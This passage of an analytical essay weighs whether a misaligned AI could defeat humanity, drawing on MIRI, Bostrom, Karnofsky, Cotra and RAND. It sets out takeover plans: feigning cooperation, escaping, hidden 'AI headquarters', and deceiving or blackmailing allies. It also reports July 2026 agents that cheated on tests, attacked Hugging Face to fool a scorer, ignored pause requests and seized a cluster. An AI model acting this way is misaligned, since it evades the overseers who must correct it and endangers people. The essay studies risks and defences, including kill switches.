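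Leela also had practice that an AI trying to defeat humanity would lack. Its developers trained it against programs that imitate human players, and by December 2025 the handicap versions had played more than a million games online. An AI planning a war could rehearse parts of it, such as breaking into computer networks. But it could not fight the whole war many times against real governments, and any simulation of them would be far less accurate than a chess program's model of human play.

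A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life beat the chess program Leela within about ten attempts when it started without bishops and knights. Once Leela had lost a few more pieces, it had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. He concluded that superhuman search helps much more when there are many options than when there are few. That fits the example of noughts and crosses, and it means that the side with more resources benefits from anything that narrows the other side's options.

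### A lead in technology

MIRI expects an AI to win mainly through better technology rather than more skillful use of the same technology, just as a modern army would beat an 11th-century one. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking.

An 11th-century commander could not have prepared for a guided missile, because he lacked the concepts to imagine one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs who saw Spanish ships for the first time and did not know what guns could do. Technology was only part of the reason Cortés won, so the 1991 Gulf War is a clearer example. An American-led coalition, with equipment perhaps a generation ahead of Iraq's, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about six weeks and lost a few hundred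 soldiers. But the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the new weapons worked so well because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their defensive positions badly. If he is right, better weapons and better decisions multiply each other's effect, and a superintelligence might have both.

The usual objection is that developing a technology takes experiments as well as thinking, and cells and metals don't react faster when the scientist is more intelligent. MIRI accepts that 10,000 times as much thinking would not produce 10,000 times as much progress, just as a car that is a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. If thinking takes up a share *s* of development time and becomes 10,000 times faster, while the other steps take as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 −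 s) + s/10,000).

| Share of development time spent thinking | Overall speed-up | Time needed for 1,000 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 500 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 years |
| 99% | 99 times | 10 years |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 5 weeks |

Unless the work is almost all thinking, experiments soon limit its speed. MIRI replies that an AI would plan its work so that it needed fewer of them. Google's programmers test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every experiment is slow to a mind that thinks very fast, so it would plan and simulate every project the way those designers do. If it needed only a tenth of the experimental time, the 99% case would take about 13 months instead of ten years. It could also run many experiments at once if it had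 enough laboratories.

Planning can replace experiment more in some fields than in others. Engineers can simulate a spacecraft's flight accurately because the physics is well understood. Nobody can yet simulate a human body or a large economy as accurately, and thinking harder cannot replace missing measurements. But an AI would not need a thousand-year lead. If it developed technology at ten times the normal pace, it would gain nine years on humans every year, and within a few years it could have a lead like the coalition's over Iraq.

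Manufacturing would cause a similar delay, because a better weapon still has to be built, which today takes mines, machine tools and a large workforce. MIRI expects an AI to get around this by favouring very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which could copy themselves and work much faster than anything on a human scale. Bacteria do copy themselves quickly, but that doesn't show that anyone, however clever, could design new microorganisms or tiny machines for a military purpose with few experiments and without attracting attention.

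The need to run experiments and build factories would mainly slow an AI down. It would change who wins only if humans used the delay to discover the AI or catch up with its technology. Sotala suggests that the delay could also lead the AI to strike early for fear of rivals.

### From hidden preparation to open attack

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter in an AI's struggle for power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He calls each a "superpower" if the AI greatly outdoes humans at it. An AI would not need all six at the start, because it could use some to acquire others. For example, an AI that was very good at redesigning itself could make itself a better hacker, and one that was very good at earning money could pay people to improve it.

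AISafety.info gives a similar list, with examples. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, made billions anonymously and never had to prove that he was human. An AI that was good at hacking could copy itself to other computers. It could also combine these methods, for instance by paying people to do laboratory work whose purpose they didn't understand.

Bostrom arranges a possible takeover in four phases:

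1. Before the critical point, researchers build an AI that still depends on them for most of its improvement.
2. The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and each improvement helps it make the next.
3. The AI makes plans and gathers resources in secret. It may pretend to be cooperative, persuade people to give it more freedom, or break out through a security flaw.
4. Once it is strong enough, it stops hiding. It might open with a strike that kills humans and disables any machines that could resist.

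The comparisons with chimpanzees and medieval armies are most convincing for the fourth phase, when the AI already has superior technology. Most of the objections concern the third phase, when the AI has to act through computers and people it doesn't fully control, and any serious mistake could expose it. An AI that skipped the second phase because further improvement proved slow would enter the third with a much smaller advantage.

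If an AI prepared in secret, there might be no war in the usual sense. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would look at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls dead within the same second". He illustrated this with microscopic machines that spread around the world unnoticed and then act together. He presented this scenario as a lower bound, since something much smarter than him could presumably think of a better plan.

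The reasoning about timing is sound. An attacker who can prepare in secret has no reason to give warning, and people shouldn't expect a smart opponent to begin with a small raid they can learn from. But a plan sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if the plan would work. Nobody has built the machines Yudkowsky describes, and scientists disagree about whether they are possible. If they can't be built, the AI would have to use slower or more visible means, and its victory might look much more like an ordinary war.

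### Limits on what intelligence can do

Critics of the case for an AI victory often argue that returns to intelligence diminish. This can mean that AI systems become harder to improve, or that each improvement adds less power. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides evidence for the first idea. It calculates that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the same holds for AI research, a system would improve itself more slowly than in a simple feedback loop. But progress could continue. If it grew only with the square root of research effort, ten thousand times the effort would still bring a hundred times the progress.

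In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists limits on what a very intelligent system could do, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, laws and customs, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to speed up progress in biology about tenfold, far less than its thinking speed would imply. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but it could not get around the laws of physics. If those laws ruled out any weapon much better than the ones humans already have, the AI could never gain a decisive lead in technology.

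Yudkowsky's main reply draws on evolution. He notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic structure, yet humans can do vastly more. He sees no sign in this history that the returns on improving brains had begun to fall by the time humans appeared. Henrich's account of culture makes the evidence harder to interpret, since part of the human advantage came from accumulated knowledge. A modest change in brains may have made culture possible, and further increases in intelligence may bring no comparable gain, but nobody knows because humans are the only example.

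Chess offers some evidence for both sides. From an equal position, Stockfish already beats a club player almost every time, so a better program could hardly win more often. When the program starts with a heavy handicap, improvements still change who wins. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that LeelaPieceOdds, which plays with a handicap, could become moderately but not hugely better. It might gain from studying a particular opponent's past games, whereas it now relies on a model of people in general. In a war, too, greater intelligence would matter most to an AI that had fewer resources than its opponent, and might still fail to make up for a very large gap.

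Another limit is that some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Weather forecasts would gain even less, because errors in small movements of air grow faster than errors in large ones. Many meteorologists put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. If politics and war are similar, an AI could not reliably foresee how a long chain of events would unfold.

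However, a commander does not need to predict everything, because a good plan leaves room for surprises. Humans face the same uncertainty, and an AI that thinks quickly could watch what happens and adjust before they had responded. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that must work the first time, must stay secret and depends on many people behaving as expected, but much less of one to an AI that can survive a few mistakes. It still affects whether the AI wins, not only when, because waiting longer does not make a chaotic system predictable.

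Weaker sides have won many wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side was much stronger in population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and more than half of those after 1950. He attributes many of these victories to strategy, such as using guerrilla warfare against an army prepared for conventional battles.

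This history is weaker evidence for either side of the debate than it may seem. Arreguín-Toft measured material strength, which an AI might lack at first, so his findings also show that a good choice of strategy can defeat an opponent with more resources. Many of the strong powers he studied, such as the United States in Vietnam, could withdraw when the war was no longer worth fighting. An AI that expected people to shut it down would not have that option, and humans fighting for survival would not give up easily either. The cases are evidence against the idea that better weapons guarantee victory, even for a side that can win almost every battle.

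Technology can also spread to the weaker side. In 1896 Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa with superior numbers and modern rifles, many of them bought from Europeans. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that new AI techniques similarly spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also says that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his argument in its analysis of interviews on a popular podcast.

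If he is right, humans would have AI help against a superintelligence. A somewhat weaker AI with far more computers and weapons might be able to stop a stronger one rather than just delay it. But discoveries spread through the industry because people publish them, change jobs or copy each other's products, and an AI that kept its best discoveries secret would give others less to copy. The defence also fails if the AIs helping humans are misaligned or side with the attacker.

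Defenders usually develop countermeasures after an attack has revealed a weakness, so they have to survive the attack first. Koçak and colleagues contrast LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. They find that the two agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how quickly new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, applies Yampolskiy's worry to engineering in general. Engineers make systems safer by switching off the ones that fail, repairing the damage and trying again, and he doubts they could do this with a system smarter than they are.

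## Could AI systems win by numbers and by control of machines?

Most arguments for an AI victory assume that the AI is far smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also win, because they would soon outnumber people and control more resources. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that such systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, and he leaves why they would want to for other essays. By defeat he means that they could kill, enslave or confine everyone.

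### How many copies could run

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, a developer can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had compared AI systems with the human brain. He imagined a system that could do anything a person can do from a computer and chose 2036 as a fairly early date for it.

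He assumed that training would take 10^30 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and that one copy would use 10^14 of them per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so the copies would work as many hours as well over a billion full-time employees. Cotra and Piper claim in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a developer whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. A company with 3,000 employees would then have the equivalent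 of 300 million.

Some of these inputs are out of date. Many forecasters no longer consider 2036 especially early, and an earlier system would probably come from a smaller training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, one of the largest runs known at the time. Karnofsky's figure is 2,000 times larger.

The computation needed to run a copy has changed too. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 fragments a second needs about 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of what Karnofsky assumed. But developers now get better results by letting models reason at length, so a copy that did a person's job well might need much more computation.

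| Assumption | Training (operations) | Running one copy (operations per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| A training run like Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| The same run, with cheaper copies | 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | 1.6 million |
| Runs grow fourfold a year from 2025 to 2030 | 5 × 10^29 | 10^14 | 160 million |

The last row assumes that training runs keep growing at the rate Epoch AI found for the largest runs up to 2024. The table does not measure how capable the copies would be, and Grok 4 was not a human-level worker. The number of copies depends heavily on when developers reach human-level AI. If they had reached it with a training run of Grok 4's size, there would have been about as many copies as a very large company has employees. A few more years of growth would bring the number close to Karnofsky's.

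On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Cold Takes essay objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that such a useful model would probably attract that much money again, and that cheaper computing would soon let someone afford both training and running copies. The objection matters mainly for a company that rents its computers, since one that owns them can use them to run copies after training ends.

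### From copies to weapons

A population of this kind would exist only on computers, but Karnofsky thinks it could still acquire physical power. He describes how in an appendix to the Cold Takes essay, though he calls the details speculative.

Copies could first make money by writing software, developing new technology or trading on financial markets, and use their earnings to rent more computers. Some would look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky expects people to do much of this work for them, since companies will want as many productive AI workers as they can get. During this period the AI systems would mostly behave well while waiting for a good moment to revolt.

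The AI systems would also need places where nobody could switch them off. If people discovered the plan while most copies ran in a few large data centres, they could shut down or bomb the centres. Karnofsky therefore imagines one or more "AI headquarters", sites with servers and factories that the AI systems control. Human allies could buy or rent the property, so that the owners or tenants on paper were people. The AI systems could also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their normal work, or offer a government something in exchange for protection.

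AI systems could recruit allies by deceiving or blackmailing people. They could also make an honest offer, telling people that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its helpers better. With enough money and help, an AI headquarters could build military equipment, sell robots with hidden controls, or hack machines that other people own. The headquarters might become so dangerous to attack that governments would hesitate even after finding it, as they do with some small countries.

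Karnofsky thinks people would still be at risk if they allowed only a few human-level systems to run. As long as powerful computers were easy to rent, one escaped system could make a few copies of itself, earn money and expand. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky writes that an outsider might see only some people running a trading firm.

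Having many copies would help more with some of these steps than with others. A million copies could search a million programs for security flaws at the same time, but they could not build a weapons factory much faster than a thousand copies could. People living nearby would also notice the factory.

Karnofsky supports the sequence mainly by comparing the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks everybody on Earth should worry in that case. Like the comparison with chimpanzees, this one leaves out the possibility of switching the AIs off. It is good evidence that opponents without bodies could do a great deal of damage, but weaker evidence that they would win.

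Secrecy matters less if people have already put AI systems in charge of many robots, vehicles and perhaps military drones, which Karnofsky considers the most likely case.

### When people only get in the way

Cotra has since described an extreme version of that case. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, she asks what would happen to a sector of the economy if every person who worked in it disappeared. Farm output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters do nothing useful without people. She defines three milestones for the sectors where this changes:

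| Milestone | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines would still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a top chess program can draw against another program only by accepting every move their own program suggests.

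Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the others. AI production includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, could reach parity a couple of years after achieving adequacy, and could reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems do. Reaching the milestones in production would then mostly require building enough robots and other machines.

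AI systems would have to master mining, electrical engineering, chip manufacturing and many other physical skills to run all of AI production better than people can. Cotra infers that by then they would be better than people at any physical task with a measurable result, including blowing things up. In her view, every country would rely completely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She thinks this would come well after the point when AI systems could only just keep themselves running without people.

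Cotra acknowledges that her dates are guesses, and her reasoning about production is weaker than her reasoning about research. Millions of AIs could do research as soon as there were enough chips to run them, but companies would still have to build the robots, mines and factories needed for production.

### Handing over the means of fighting

Cotra states that armed forces would be fully automated but doesn't explain why governments would allow it. The most likely reason is competition. People react too slowly to stop an incoming missile, so the American navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at one by itself once its crew has switched it to automatic. If AI systems made every part of a battle too fast for people to follow, an army that waited for human decisions would lose to one that did not. A government that distrusted its AI systems might still arm them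 because it feared a rival state more.

However, a government can refuse to use a better machine. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and tournaments still ban them. States face more pressure than chess organisers, but they also have more to fear from losing control. A government might keep soldiers who could refuse an order or disable a machine, even if they made its army slower. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive, for example, required designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. However, the word "appropriate" is vague, and the directive applies to only one country.

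An army could also come to depend on AI before it replaced its soldiers with robots. AI systems that filtered its intelligence, planned its supply routes and ran its communications could mislead commanders or leave units without fuel, even while people still held all the weapons. The number of robots is therefore an incomplete measure of how much control people have given up.

If armies became fully automated, an AI takeover would resemble a coup more than a war. Officers who stage a coup don't have to defeat the army, because they already command part of it. Similarly, AI systems that ran the world's armed forces would not need secret factories or new weapons. Their success would depend on how much equipment people had given them, whether anyone could still override them, and whether they acted together.

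People would have made the decisive choices years earlier, when they bought the equipment, probably for reasons unrelated to conflict with AI. In Fearon's bargaining model, each transfer of weapons to AI would worsen the terms humans could get later. Humans might receive nothing from the AI in return, because they would be arming it to protect themselves from each other.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

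Karnofsky and Cotra assume that large numbers of AI systems could act together against people's wishes. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on this. While testing how well its models could break into practice software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

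These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, had help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra and the two other investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible, and they had found a way to work out the required answers by cheating. They expected an automated scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could try to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 21 aimed to help their peers or the group.

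The agents quickly divided up the work, created mailboxes and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for some hours joined the attack, although agents often noted in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task.

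The agents did not always work well together. The agent that sent so many assignments complained of "too many duplicate efforts". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It went ahead after a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

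The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI had never installed the check they were trying to fool. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

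This was very far from a war, since the agents controlled no weapons, factories or money and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The number of AI copies in Karnofsky's estimate is more than 400,000 times the number of agents that took part in the attack. The agents were also pursuing a better test score, which doesn't require defeating humanity. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Any hidden preparation for a takeover would require such deception.

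The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. METR's account is limited because OpenAI could remove confidential details and the investigators had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material.

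### Would AI systems stay on the same side?

The incident is stronger evidence about copies of one model than about AI systems in general. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also shared a problem, because each expected to face the same scorer. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training.

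Copies of one model may have similar habits but want different things. Two agents compete if each wants more computing power for its own task. In July, one agent proposed setting traps that would send information about the scorer back to the group, but it removed its own trap shortly before finishing because the trap might have spoiled its result. An agent that joined a rebellion would risk much more than a test score if the rebellion failed.

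Readers raised this problem in the comments on Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay. One suggested that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might end their cooperation. Another asked why AI systems built for different purposes would not be as varied as people. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but that developers who used very similar methods might well produce systems with more in common with each other than with humans.

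Copies of an AI system could have an advantage over human rebels in predicting whether others will join them. People who plan a revolt have to guess, and many revolts fail because too few join. A copy could estimate what another copy would do from what it would do in the same position. METR noticed that AI agents often understood very short messages with almost no context, and suggested that this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

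Some AI systems might side with people. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power between AI systems would prevent many disasters, but says it would not help if all of them had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. So it matters whether every system would turn against people. In 1857, for example, most of the Bengal Army, the largest of the three armies through which Britain controlled India, rebelled. The other two stayed mostly loyal, and Britain used them and newly recruited troops from Punjab to put the rebellion down. If half of the world's AI systems stayed loyal, people would have as many systems defending them as attacking them.

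It might be hard to tell which AI systems were loyal. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had, and it often accepted the agents' view of what they were doing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. However, OpenAI's AI monitoring system reliably flagged the agents' behaviour when the company later ran it on the records. OpenAI says the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running at the time.

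### Who would get to the computers first?

Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be no threat if people switched them off before they had a safe place to run. None of the agents in July had such a place. They stopped when their runs ended, and newer agents could continue their work through the shared board only because OpenAI kept launching new agents.

But people were slow to understand what was happening. OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so the company fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board within about a day. Karnofsky had predicted in 2022 that scattered incidents like this would happen and that people would keep using AI.

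A reader of the Cold Takes post expected that clearer signs of a takeover would unite people, since almost everyone would lose from one. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed. After the July incident, OpenAI accepted considerable losses by locking away the research model and pausing some of its training. A country would lose far more by switching off AI systems that ran its hospitals, banks and air defences. A government that depended on those systems would need much stronger evidence before it acted, and it might have only the systems' own reports as evidence.

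## How could humanity fight back?

At the start of a conflict with an AI, humans would control almost everything physical. They run the power stations and chip factories, own the buildings that house the computers, and command the armed forces. They can also switch the computers off. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer says that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", because someone could pull the plug or block its internet access.

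Some of these advantages work faster than others. A data centre stops once it loses grid power and its backup supply runs out. Closing the chip factories would prevent AI systems from expanding onto new hardware, but the chips already installed would keep working for years. An army can destroy a data centre in minutes if it knows which one to attack and the government accepts the consequences.

### How the advantages shrink

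A trained model is a set of files, so shutting down one computer that runs it does not affect copies elsewhere. Large commercial models already run in several data centres at once, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out. Other models are free to download, and NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that their developers may not control the hardware that runs them. Control of chip production also matters less as the number of existing chips grows.

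Where the AI is running would limit the use of armed force against it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay is about states attacking each other's AI projects, but the same limit would apply if a dangerous AI were running in a rival's data centres and the rival's government refused to act.

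Even inside one country, cutting the power may be slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. Officials would first have to find the computers. After the power was cut, on-site backup power could keep the AI running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the company refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.

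Legislators could remove the legal obstacles, and some are trying. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would ensure that developers can slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill in September. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). President Trump has said that "we always have something to stop them", which Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) interprets as a hint at kill switches.

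*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. Unlike a refinery, however, a misaligned AI would have a reason to prepare for being shut down. A developer's kill switch also works only on computers the developer controls. It is therefore a good defence if the AI misbehaves early, but a poor one once the AI has spread to other computers.

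Using the switch would also do more harm as people came to rely on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the loss of a model could disrupt companies' work overnight. A hospital or power company could limit the damage by keeping staff and equipment that can work without AI. But many organisations adopt AI to avoid paying for such staff and equipment, so they may lose the ability to work without it unless governments require them to keep it.

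### Three emergency measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers how to counter an AI that has already spread around the world. He assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe, can act in the physical world and can survive without human maintainers. He examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

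**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires. Humanity could try to use this pulse to destroy the electronics and power supplies the AI depends on. Near the maximum field strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can permanently damage small components.

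Buildings weaken an electromagnetic pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are often well shielded. Many devices also have some built-in protection against static electricity. Nobody can reliably predict the overall damage, and the only full test would be a real attack.

It would also take many weapons. To reach the highest field strengths on the ground, a bomb must explode below about 100 kilometres, and only some 100,000 square kilometres beneath it then receive more than three quarters of the maximum. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would therefore take

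15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Bigger bombs would not help much, because the field levels off above a certain explosive power. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions.

The harm to people would be enormous. A slower part of the same pulse could wreck electricity networks, and most cities would then soon lose running water, refrigeration and much of their medical care. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting, and an AI in shielded buildings might recover sooner than people did. If the targets are few and known, Vermeer thinks governments would do better to cut the power to them.

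**Internet shutdown.** This measure would stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways of doing it:

- *Routing.* The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Nearly all of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act at once.
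- *The address directory.* The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the directory exists mainly for the convenience of people, so an AI might not need it.
- *Physical connections.* Engineers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

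A shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete it, and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services, armed forces, and power and water operators would lose services they rely on. The death toll would depend on which services failed and for how long.

**Specialised AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could fight a rogue AI over computer networks. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI uses and consume their computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than the other measures, but either might get out of control.

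Neither exists, and the more closely people restrict the hunter, the less able it may be to defeat an unrestricted opponent. Its main advantage would be hardware, because people could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many defended machines. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two measures, though still highly speculative.

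He finds none of the three reliable, even in combination. This is a serious result, but much of it follows from the scenario he chose, in which the AI has spread worldwide and no longer needs people. By then humanity has lost most of its early advantages. He says little about a conflict in which people discover the AI while it still occupies a few known sites. He also assumes that one country acts alone. Governments that had planned together could each disconnect networks and shut down data centres on their own territory, with less fear of starting a nuclear war.

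### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond before they know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times with different groups, starting in the spring of 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers in two-hour sessions.

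In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through the world's computer systems and begun to take over factories. They have made no demands, and their motives are unknown.

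The participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. For an attack by terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

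Participants favoured measures that made sense no matter who was responsible: strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of these machines, and many come from abroad.

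After learning that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a prepared channel to the Chinese government. One group realised that it might not be able to trust its own telephones and computers. Two groups discussed the public's role. Some participants in them wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

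RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario, so the exercise is weak evidence about who would win, but it is better evidence about where a defence might fail first. During the week when the officials were uncertain, a mistaken accusation could have started a war between nuclear powers while the agents kept spreading. To reduce that danger, rival governments would need a way to compare evidence quickly, even without fully trusting each other. NDTV Profit has since reported that the United States and China agreed on an AI safety hotline.

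### Would the defenders have powerful AI too?

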